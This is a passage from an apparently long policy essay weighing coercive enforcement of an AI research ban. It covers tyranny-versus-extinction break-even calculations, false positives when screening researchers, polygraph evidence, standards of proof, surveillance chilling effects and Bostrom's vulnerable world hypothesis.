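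Steel responds by looking for a version of the principle that supports the precaution without also counting against it. A supporter of coercion could define the relevant harm as human extinction alone, but she would have to explain why permanent tyranny matters too little to include. Enforcement might also threaten human survival. The draft treaty allows countries to disrupt a dangerous project abroad, and disrupting one that belonged to a nuclear power could lead to nuclear war.

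A smaller precaution passes the test more easily. If a regulator suspends an engineer's licence for six months and a court can review the decision, nobody gains enough power to end elections. A strong rule against irreversible catastrophe might therefore support the suspension without also forbidding it. The consistency objection counts most against powers so broad and lasting that a government could use them to entrench itself.

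### Tyranny and the current course

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that the means of slowing AI down create a risk of their own. Supporters of a slowdown often leave this risk out and compare a large risk of extinction with a short delay in AI's benefits, which makes delay look obviously better. Whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would have enormous power, especially at a time when democracies are weakening. The result might be a permanent authoritarian society with so much suffering that it would be worse than having no future at all. thedavidsj, who helped advise the American government on chip export controls, thinks this risk is probably much greater than the risk such controls would prevent.

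The essayist thedavidsj rejects the comparison that supporters of chip controls often make between AI chips and uranium, which governments already track. Large quantities of uranium are useful mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch a nuclear power station without watching the people who use its electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. After months of looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while preserving users' privacy, thedavidsj concluded that there probably isn't one. Even so, thedavidsj accepts some export controls and rules that require sellers to know their customers.

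By this argument, chip controls may be gentler on each engineer than prosecution but give a government far more power than prosecuting ten people would. Measures against individuals carry another danger, because a leader with the power to silence or confine dangerous researchers can use it against journalists and political opponents just by calling them dangerous.

Scher and colleagues think the current course carries more authoritarian risk than the treaty they propose. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give governments time to prepare for that. To limit abuse of the treaty, they propose that several countries share control, that the law define each power narrowly, and that governments be open about how they use these powers.

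Their reply has force, but the main motivation for the treaty is a different scenario, in which a superintelligence kills everyone. A small group can rule through a superintelligence only if the system obeys them. Since Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence in time, they should also think this path to tyranny is less likely. That risk matters more to someone who thinks control will be easy. However, weaker AI could also help a government watch and manipulate its citizens, with or without a treaty.

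Their safeguards are also incomplete. China and the United States would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the treaty so that it can adapt quickly. This might be useful in an emergency, but fewer governments would be able to block an abuse.

### How much risk of tyranny is too much?

Suppose a set of coercive powers would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. It would also add a chance *q* of permanent tyranny. Count extinction as a loss of 1 and permanent tyranny as a loss of *t*, so that *t* is 0.5 if tyranny is half as bad. The powers do more good than harm only if the extinction risk they remove outweighs the tyranny risk they add:

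0.001 × 1 > *q* × *t*

With *t* at 0.5, the two sides are equal when *q* is 0.002, so anyone who thinks the powers have more than a 1 in 500 chance of leading to permanent tyranny should reject them. In general, the break-even value of *q* is the cut in extinction risk divided by *t*.

| Cut in extinction risk | Badness of tyranny (extinction = 1) | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.1 | 1% |
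| 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 2 | 0.05% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.5 | 2% |

The answer also depends on the overall probability of catastrophe. If the powers remove one hundredth of the risk, an estimated total risk of 10% means a cut of 0.1 percentage points and a break-even *q* of 0.2%. With an estimate of 0.1%, the break-even *q* falls to 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. The formula leaves out the direct harm to researchers and the lost benefits of AI, and counting them would lower the break-even point further.

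The value of *q* should be a net figure. If the powers create a 0.5% chance of permanent tyranny but also prevent a 0.4% chance that a company would impose such a tyranny with its own AI, *q* is 0.1%, which is below the break-even point. Scher and colleagues need this calculation to come out in their favor, but neither they nor thedavidsj give numbers for it.

Only permanent tyranny counts toward *q*, so if one tyranny in ten would last forever, a 2% chance of any tyranny corresponds to a *q* of 0.2%.

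Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely, but the formula can still help legislators see when a safeguard is worth having even though it weakens a measure. Suppose the powers start with a *q* of 0.3%, which is too high. Adding an expiry date halves *q* to 0.15% but makes the powers slightly less effective, so that they cut extinction risk by 0.09 percentage points. The break-even point falls to 0.18%, but *q* is now below it, so the law is justified.

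### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A calculation that multiplies probability by harm can go badly wrong when the harm has no upper limit. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fantastic reward. Pascal barely believes him, but the mugger can always promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet seems worthwhile.

An official could use the same argument to justify detaining a student. Suppose her work has a one in a trillion chance of causing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 0.008 lives. But if the official also counts 10^16 people who might live in the future, the expected loss is 10,000 lives. If he counts even more people, the case for detaining her becomes stronger, although he has learned nothing new about her.

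A principle that permits anything once the stakes are large enough would also permit him to detain the student's children to make her cooperate. Evidence would hardly matter, because he could always make up for a weak accusation by imagining a larger disaster. His reasoning could just as easily support leaving her free. She might have a one in a trillion chance of discovering how to make superintelligence safe, and detaining her could then cause the extinction he fears. Since nobody can tell which chance is larger, the calculation doesn't justify detaining her.

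This objection is weak against someone who puts the overall risk at 10%, because 10% isn't tiny. It is much stronger against measures aimed at one person, whose own contribution to the risk may be tiny even if the total risk is high.

If 50,000 researchers each added a one in a million chance of catastrophe, together they would add about 5%, so it would be reckless for a state to ignore every risk below some threshold. A sensible compromise is to consider the combined risk when writing rules for everyone, such as licences or safety checks, and a person's own contribution when singling them out as dangerous. If a researcher then breaks the rules, the state can punish the breach without claiming that she nearly caused a catastrophe.

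Another response is to give bad outcomes more weight without letting them decide everything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a way of doing this, arguing that people may reasonably prefer to avoid risk even when it lowers their average result. A state that reasons this way must give extra weight to tyranny as well as extinction, so it still has to make the break-even calculation. A firm limit on what officials may do to a person would be simpler, but it would apply even when a catastrophe was very likely and only a forbidden act could stop it.

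### Fear and burdens on a minority

Governments rarely make such calculations calmly. *Fear and Liberty* (Sunstein, 2004) describes two mistakes that lead frightened people to restrict liberty too much. People who use the *availability heuristic* judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example, so one vivid attack can make similar attacks seem far more likely than they are. *Probability neglect* means focusing on the worst case without considering how likely it is.

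After the attack on Hugging Face, legislators could point to a striking example of AI agents out of control. But the availability heuristic can also make people underestimate a danger that has never occurred, such as human extinction. Sunstein's argument is therefore a reason to check public fears of AI, not evidence that they are exaggerated.

He adds a political explanation in the 2005 chapter of the same name. Governments responding to a threat often restrict the liberty of particular groups rather than everyone. During the Second World War, the United States interned Japanese Americans, while most other Americans kept their freedom. When a burden falls on a minority, the majority can feel safer while giving up little, so it has less reason to ask whether the measure works.

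AI researchers are a small minority too, perhaps tens of thousands of people. Many are well paid and have powerful employers, so they are less vulnerable than the people America interned. But few voters would lose anything if the government searched researchers' homes or took away their passports, and foreign researchers usually can't vote against the politicians responsible. One test is whether voters would accept the same search or travel ban themselves if it were expected to reduce risk by the same amount.

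In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues challenge Sunstein's view that public fear is mostly error. They argue that people's views of risk reflect their values, including how they think society should be organised, and they criticise Sunstein's wish to give politically insulated experts more authority. Someone who distrusts large companies may worry more about reckless AI laboratories, while someone who distrusts the state may worry more about the police. Experts can't settle that disagreement by correcting people's estimates of the risk. In AI, many experts also work for the companies that a law would restrict.

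Sunstein also recommends firm rules. In a passage from *Laws of Fear* quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020), he argues that sensible governments protect liberties more than a perfect case-by-case calculation would. Since governments are unlikely to calculate perfectly, he considers such rules a justifiable second best. A legislature could, for example, forbid long detention without a trial, however alarming the forecast. The rule might prevent officials from stopping a real catastrophe, and people who think such a catastrophe is likely will find that risk harder to accept. But without the rule, officials would have to decide during a crisis whether a detention power carried more than a 1 in 500 chance of permanent tyranny.

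## How many innocent researchers would be caught?

A state that bans some AI research has to find the people who break the ban. Any test it uses, such as an interview, a background check or software that searches a company's code for forbidden experiments, will sometimes flag someone innocent. How often this happens depends on three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of violators that the test catches, *specificity* is the share of innocent people that it clears, and the *base rate* is the share of violators among everyone tested.

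### Screening 50,000 researchers

Suppose a ban applies to 50,000 researchers and 50 of them are secretly breaking it, so the base rate is 0.1%. The state screens everyone with a test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people.

| | Violators | Innocent people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags them | 45 | 2,498 | 2,543 |
| Test clears them | 5 | 47,452 | 47,457 |
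| Total | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 |

Only 45 of the 2,543 people who fail the test are violators, or 1.8%, so someone who fails is about 98% likely to be innocent. An official who hears that the test clears 95% of innocent people could easily conclude, wrongly, that anyone who fails is 95% likely to be guilty.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any test:

share of flagged people who are guilty = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

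Of the researchers who fail the test, the fraction who are guilty is the share of all researchers who are guilty and fail, divided by the share who fail for any reason. Here that is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8%.

Violators make up a small share of the people who fail the test because innocent researchers outnumber them by 999 to 1, and even a small error rate produces many false positives. Catching every violator would raise that share only to 2%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but even if the test flagged just one in a thousand innocent people, slightly more than half of those who failed would be innocent.

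### Adding a second test

The state could give a second test to everyone who fails the first. Suppose the second test is as accurate as the first and independent of it, meaning that innocent people who failed the first are no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. Each failed test then multiplies the odds of guilt by 18, because each test flags 90% of violators and 5% of innocent people.

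| Tests failed | Violators | Innocent people | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 2,498 | 1.8% |
| Two | 41 | 125 | 24% |
| Three | 36 | 6 | 85% |

Two tests spare about 2,400 innocent people, but three out of four remaining suspects are innocent. After a third test, most of the remaining suspects are violators, but 14 of the original 50 violators have escaped detection by passing at least one test.

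### The polygraph study

The United States once planned to screen thousands of scientists in this way. In 1999, after officials suspected the nuclear weapons scientist Wen Ho Lee of spying for China, the Department of Energy began to develop a polygraph programme for about 800 employees. Congress extended the programme to 13,000 people that October and to about 20,000 the next year (Cumming, 2003, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*). A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying.

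The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this kind of screening. Its committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Only four also asked the general questions that screening relies on, such as whether an employee has ever revealed secrets. Most of the relevant research was of low quality, and the participants rarely had as much to lose as a real suspect. The committee concluded that polygraphs could detect lies about a specific incident much better than chance but far from perfectly, and were almost certainly less accurate in screening.

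The committee illustrated the consequences with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. It assumed the test was more accurate than it believed a polygraph could be, and compared two thresholds for failing.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
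| Set to spare innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

The committee judged the polygraph's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". It accepted that polygraphs might deter spies or prompt confessions, but said that any agency using them should respond to a failed test only by investigating further, not by firing anyone.

Police experience with polygraphs can be misleading here. The National Research Council calculated that if half of 10,000 people are guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, between 83% and 98% of those who fail the same test are guilty. The test is no more accurate in that setting, but the base rate of guilt is 500 times higher.

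Later research has not overturned the conclusion on screening. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the next 15 years of studies on the most common type of polygraph test and found that the council's main conclusions still held. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, were more favourable. They combined 138 datasets and found a correlation of 0.69 between the truth and the test result, where 1 would be perfect. They also argued that laboratory results carry over to real cases, but accepted that spies are probably very rare among people who take a security screening test. If a polygraph were right about 95% of spies and 95% of innocent employees, it would still flag about 53 innocent people for every spy it caught in the imagined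 workforce.

The Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs for general screening in October 2006 (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*). For AI, Scher lists lie detection among the possible ways to check compliance with a research ban, but notes that scientists have not shown it to be reliable for screening. Scher suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. That is consistent with the council's advice, as long as the state doesn't suspend people while they wait for the investigation.

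### How many people could do frontier research?

The number of false positives also depends on how many people the state screens. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of researchers, and several counts by Scher and colleagues range from thousands to tens of millions. The table applies the same test to four of the groups they counted, assuming that each contains 50 violators.

| Group | Approximate size | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
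|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 250 | 15% |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 3,500 | 1.3% |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 50,000 | 0.09% |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million | 500,000 | 0.009% |

The range is so wide because the smallest count covers people who build frontier models now, and the largest covers people who might learn to contribute. Scher and colleagues also think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to build a frontier model.

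The counts are rough. Scher and colleagues reached 5,000 by adding up the contributors listed for six AI models, 2,708 in total, and then allowing for companies such as Anthropic that don't publish full lists. Their count of a million hardware employees includes everyone at Samsung and Intel, most of whom have nothing to do with AI research. The right number may also change. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but few or no human experts. The state would then have to look for people with chips, whatever their training.

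Nobody knows the number of violators either. Scher's guess that a ban would leave 1–10% of the present research effort suggests a much higher base rate than 0.1%. If 1% of 50,000 researchers carried on, 15% of the people who failed the test would be guilty, and if 10% carried on, 67% would be. But the share of effort that remains isn't the same as the share of researchers who carry on, and some of the remaining work might happen in countries where the state can't test anyone.

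A state can raise the base rate by testing only people it has some reason to suspect. Suppose inspectors find an unregistered computing cluster. Twenty people have access to it, and five of them are using it for forbidden research. On average, the test would flag 4.5 of the violators and fewer than one of the 15 innocent people, so about 86% of those flagged would be guilty. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects, and both can give a state reason to suspect particular people.

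### How sure must the state be?

Once the state knows how likely a person is to be a violator, it still has to decide whether that is enough to act on. Let *p* be the probability that she is a violator, *B* the benefit of restraining a true violator, and *C* the cost of restraining an innocent person. The expected benefit of restraining her is *p* × *B* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If comparing harms in this way is permissible at all, the state should act when the benefit is larger, which means when

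*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) traces this approach to the legal scholars John Kaplan and Alan Cullison, who developed it independently in the 1960s. They started from the English jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, *C* is 10 and *B* is 1, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

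Other writers have preferred different ratios. Voltaire's two guilty people to one innocent would give 67%, and Benjamin Franklin's hundred to one would give 99%. *n Guilty Men*, an essay on the history of these ratios, quotes a basketball coach who chose four, which would give 80%. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, argues that Blackstone's principle became prominent partly because death was the only penalty for many crimes, and that this history doesn't justify it today. The formula also depends on the type of penalty, since a wrongful six-week suspension does far less harm than a wrongful life sentence.

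DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that the ratio of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted depends on the standard of proof, how many defendants are guilty, and how well juries can tell. A 91% threshold therefore does not mean that courts will free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict. Suppose the evidence against each of 100 defendants makes guilt 95% likely. A court with a 91% threshold would convict them all, including about five innocent people, and free nobody who was guilty.

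The threshold also depends on how people value correct decisions. Jellema describes a proposal by the legal scholar Erik Lillquist that scores a correct conviction as +1, a wrongful acquittal as −1, a correct acquittal as 0 and a wrongful conviction as −10. Convicting a guilty person is then worth 2 points more than acquitting them, so *B* is 2 and the threshold falls to 83%.

For AI developers, the benefit can be enormous. Suppose that restraining an innocent researcher is as bad as one death, and that restraining a violator removes her whole marginal risk of causing human extinction. With 8 billion lives at stake, the formula gives these thresholds:

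| Marginal risk | Expected lives saved (*B*) | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 99% |
| One in a billion | 8 | 11% |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 0.01% |

If each violator's marginal risk is one in a billion, the state should not restrain someone who has failed only one test, because she is 1.8% likely to be guilty. But it should restrain everyone who fails two independent tests, even though three-quarters of them are innocent.

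If the marginal risk is one in a million, the threshold is lower than the base rate, so the state could restrain all 50,000 researchers without testing any of them. If it did test them, the 47,457 who passed would only narrowly stay free, since their chance of being guilty is about 0.011% and the threshold is 0.012%.

The estimated probability of catastrophe can therefore matter more than the evidence against a particular researcher. Two officials might agree that she is 2% likely to be a violator. If one estimates her marginal risk at one in a billion and the other at one in ten million, their thresholds for restraining her are 11% and 0.12%, so only the second would do so. If others would replace her, *B* is zero and no amount of proof would justify restraining her.

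Jellema considers sanctions meant to prevent future crimes, where *p* is the probability that someone will offend unless stopped. This probability is harder to estimate than the probability that she has already offended, and the two can differ, since a guilty researcher may have given up the work. Some legal systems require courts to find that the predicted risk is high and to be confident in that prediction. A similar rule for AI could stop officials from detaining someone on a guess about her marginal risk.

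### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the harm to the innocent researcher who is restrained, but she may be working on AI safety. If her work lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, restraining her causes 8 expected deaths in addition to the harm to her, so *C* is 9. For a violator who raises the risk by the same amount, the threshold then rises from 11% to 53%. The National Research Council made a similar point about nuclear scientists, whose loss could damage national security.

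Officials can also overestimate *p* by counting the same mistake twice. Suppose a researcher fails a screening test because her lawful experiments look like forbidden ones. A second reviewer who reads the same records, or a second copy of the same AI reviewer, may make the same error. If half of the innocent people who failed the first test also fail the second, only 3% of those who fail both are guilty, compared with 24% if the tests were independent. An official who assumed independence would restrain about 1,250 innocent people to stop 41 violators. The council warned that letting examiners see each other's results makes them agree more often but probably makes the final decision less accurate.

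An average error rate can hide bias against a group. The council found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show bodily responses that examiners associate with lying. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 researchers belong to a minority that breaks the ban no more often than anyone else. If the test wrongly flags 10% of innocent people in the minority and 3.75% of other innocent people, the overall error rate is still 5%, but the minority receives 40% of the false accusations despite being a fifth of the researchers. Failing the test is also weaker evidence against them, because only 0.9% of the minority researchers who fail are guilty, compared with 2.3% of the others who fail.

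Some accusations come from people rather than tests. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers and points to an American scheme that pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards may bring in honest witnesses who would otherwise stay silent, but they also give people a reason to report a colleague on weak evidence. Suppose that without rewards, people report 30 of the 50 violators and 250 innocent researchers. If rewards raise those numbers to 40 and 1,000, the state learns of ten more violators, but the share of reports that are correct falls from 11% to 4%. A violator could also accuse innocent colleagues to keep investigators busy.

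Suppose investigators can examine 500 people a year and always reach the right answer. If the test flags 2,543 people and investigators take the cases in random order, they will find about nine violators in the first year, while the other 36 flagged violators wait and may still be working. A stricter test that caught only 60% of violators but wrongly flagged just 0.5% of innocent people would produce 280 cases. Investigators could finish them all within the year and find 30 violators.

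A backlog harms innocent people too. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, according to a commission that the National Research Council quotes, and some of the officers affected were effectively suspended for years. The stricter test would spare most innocent researchers that wait, but 20 violators would pass it. The council found that security officials widely treated a pass as proof of innocence. If officials made the same mistake here, those 20 would be free to continue.

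## When may researchers be watched?

A state can make fewer false accusations if it gathers more evidence before it acts, but to gather evidence it usually has to watch people. Most of them will turn out to be innocent and never face a penalty. Watching them still needs a justification, because surveillance itself does harm.

### What surveillance takes from a person

Suppose inspectors read everything that a researcher named Tom Akers writes for a year, find no wrongdoing and close the file. They now know that he is looking for another job, that he thinks his manager is a fool and that his wife is ill. Akers no longer controls who knows these things. That is a loss even if he never finds out, just as secretly reading a diary wrongs its owner.

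Akers will also behave differently if he suspects that someone is watching. Researchers depend on colleagues who admit mistakes and tell each other when an idea is bad. He may stop asking about a strange result if the question could end up in a file, and he may wonder which of his colleagues is an informant if the state rewards informing.

A researcher who is being watched may also explore fewer ideas. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people develop new beliefs best away from public view, and that surveillance pushes them towards conventional ones. Most research ideas start out half-formed, and many are wrong. A researcher who might have to defend each one to an inspector will probably write fewer down.

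Bellaby (2021), in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, argues that people need privacy, autonomy and physical safety together, so a lot of one does not make up for having none of another. This counts against defending surveillance of Akers on the ground that it makes Akers safer. But Bellaby also thinks that privacy comes in degrees, and that a state needs a more serious threat to justify collecting more intimate information.

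### Measuring the chilling effect

A chilling effect is hard to measure because nobody records what people decide not to do. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency (NSA), that revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. If people then avoided Wikipedia articles about terrorism, fear of surveillance is a plausible explanation, because reading Wikipedia is legal.

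The data cover 48 English articles matching terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb", that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Between January 2012 and August 2014, readers opened these articles more than 81 million times. Average monthly views fell by 19% after the disclosures, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

A simple average can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling. A regression that allows for the earlier trend puts the immediate drop at about a third, but the page on Hamas distorts this figure because its views rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. The table excludes that page and compares the rest with other parts of Wikipedia.

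| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | −24% | Growth turned into decline |
| The 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns | −26% | Growth turned into decline |
| Security agencies | −19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Continued to grow |

Since traffic to the whole site fell by 15% that month, surveillance may explain only about 10 percentage points of the drop in terrorism articles. The evidence for a lasting effect is also fragile, because the change in trend is statistically significant only if the Hamas page is excluded. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures and made the later drop look larger. Page views also do not show why people stayed away. In a survey, 415 internet users rated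 how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average rating of 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 suggests some reluctance but not general fear.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google, where searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the disclosures.

These figures may not carry over to AI researchers, who might be more cautious than the public because they could lose their careers over something they read or wrote. A ban is meant to make people give up forbidden work, so the harm lies in the lawful work they also give up. A safety researcher might avoid studying how agents deceive their monitors, because her notes would resemble those of someone building such an agent. The vaguer the offence, the more lawful work people will avoid, which is another objection to the British draft's ban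 on "facilitating" superintelligence.

### Whom the state watches, and where

Targeted monitoring is directed at a particular person because of evidence about them, while blanket monitoring covers everyone in a group. Targeted monitoring is usually more intrusive, and it can ruin the person's reputation if it becomes public. Blanket monitoring singles nobody out, but almost everyone it affects has given the state no reason to watch them.

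Where researchers are monitored matters as much as how many are monitored. At work, the employer owns the computers and can tell staff what it records, and staff can still send private messages on their own phones. At home, monitoring also captures relatives and visitors, and the researcher has nowhere more private to go. Consent to monitoring at work means less, though, if every job in the field requires the same software. Monitoring software on a work laptop can also record what researchers do at home if they use the laptop there.

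Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, several of which act directly on people. Scher sorts them by priority, based on an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. The table instead ranks seven of them from least to most intrusive.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it takes from people |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channel | Staff can report a secret project securely, perhaps anonymously | Some trust among colleagues |
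| Interview | Inspectors ask what a researcher has worked on since the ban | Freedom to keep silent |
| Work-device monitoring | Software records activity on work computers, and outside inspectors oversee it | Privacy in what they do on those computers |
| Controlled workplace | Staff work in a secured building without personal devices | Private contact with the outside world during the day |
| Lie detection | An examiner records bodily responses to questions | Control over what their bodies reveal |
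| Sting | An undercover agent invites a researcher to join a fake secret project | Confidence that people are who they say they are |
| Intelligence gathering | Agencies intercept messages, follow money and question people close to a researcher | Privacy at home and in relationships, often without their knowledge |

How a measure is carried out can change this order. An interview can be worse than monitoring software if the interviewer threatens the researcher's family. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. A sting is worse if the agent offers enough money to recruit someone who would never have looked for a secret project.

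Intelligence gathering is especially intrusive when agencies do not yet know whom they are looking for, because they must search among people they have no reason to suspect. Scher notes that secret AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace. Agencies would therefore have to rely more on what people say and write.

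Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could damage lawful research by applying them badly. Scher thinks whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, while some other mechanisms would need extremely careful design. Scher also counts whistleblowers among the best ways to find secret projects, so whistleblower channels, the least intrusive mechanism in the table, are a good place to start.

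Workplace monitoring and security measures can also interfere with whistleblowing. If an engineer drafts a report to inspectors on a monitored computer, her employer may be able to read it. If she works in a secured building without a phone, she cannot make a discreet call from there. A state that adopts workplace monitoring therefore has to keep the whistleblower channel outside it, or it may lose its best source of information.

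### Bostrom's vulnerable world

All these mechanisms depend on the state being able to narrow its attention to some group. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies so dangerous that the state might have to watch everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

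His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough from its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

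- States cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to stop almost all illegal acts by individuals and small groups, even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

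He illustrates very intensive surveillance with a hypothetical "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to AI systems, which classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces unless an investigation needs them, and both software and people monitor the officers.

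Bostrom does not recommend that governments introduce the "freedom tag", whose Orwellian name he chose deliberately. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that a general defence against technologies that let individuals kill millions would require surveillance of everyone, everywhere, in real time. This reason for surveillance grows stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable, but he does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. As a starting point, he suggests more modest steps, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and closer monitoring of the scientists who work there.

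The argument gives less support to watching AI researchers than it may seem to. It is a case for the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and many people support AI research. Bostrom also distinguishes the danger of a race to build superintelligence from that of a home-made bomb, because the race arises when a few powerful groups have reasons to take risks. He says it is less clear how domestic surveillance would help with dangers of that kind, and thinks it could make them worse. While AI research needs data centres, the state could watch those instead of the researchers. Freedom tags would make more sense if the research could be done without them.

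### Objections to watching everyone

One dispute is whether the world is vulnerable at all. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. Nobody can test either view in the usual way, since both concern all possible future technologies. Nielsen used to assume that the world was friendly but now takes seriously the possibility that it is vulnerable, partly because nuclear weapons seemed absurd until physicists understood them.

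Other critics accept the danger but prefer different remedies. Vaccines and protective equipment, for example, might stop an engineered virus without anyone watching biologists. Bostrom's definition of a "black ball" partly answers this objection, because it covers only technologies against which ordinary defences would fail. But this also means that anyone who wants to justify surveillance has to show that those defences would fail, as well as that the technology is dangerous.

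Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn model makes invention look more random than it is. He proposes a map of possible technologies, so that governments could find the dangerous ones in advance and steer research away from them. He also argues that oppression can turn people against humanity. Harsh surveillance might therefore make some people dangerous. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after China's Cultural Revolution destroys her family.

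A novel is weak evidence for this, and the effect might not matter much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 to 10%, because one such person could be enough. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would raise the risk only slightly.

Critics also worry about how governments would use such a system. Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global output and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. But that saving would tempt governments to use the system against minor offences, and later perhaps against protests.

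Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific danger before building a surveillance system, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. A government could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that officials might use home cameras lawfully for years before worse people take control of them. Bostrom agrees that this risk is real. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and adds that a system designed carefully in a calm period might prevent a worse one in a crisis. Both replies depend on later governments leaving the safeguards in place.

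### Everyone at a laboratory

Bellaby adapts just-war theory to intelligence work, and his six criteria help with less extreme cases. Just cause, authority, last resort and proportionality work much as they do for other coercive measures. The other two are *right intention*, which requires officials to use a method only for its stated purpose, and *discrimination*, which requires them to distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else.

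Suppose a research ban is in force, and a regulator wants monitoring software on the work computers of all 2,000 people at a frontier laboratory. Bellaby thinks the NSA's mass collection lacked a just cause because it did not respond to a clear, direct threat. The laboratory is different, since its staff have the skills, chips and models that the banned research requires. Anyone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously therefore has a specific reason to monitor the laboratory.

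Bellaby holds that a person's job, or the information they have, can make them a legitimate target. This covers an engineer who trains models but is unlikely to cover a cook or a payroll clerk. He would allow only mild methods against people loosely connected to a threat. A regulator could therefore keep records of everyone who enters the building, but install monitoring software only for those who can run experiments.

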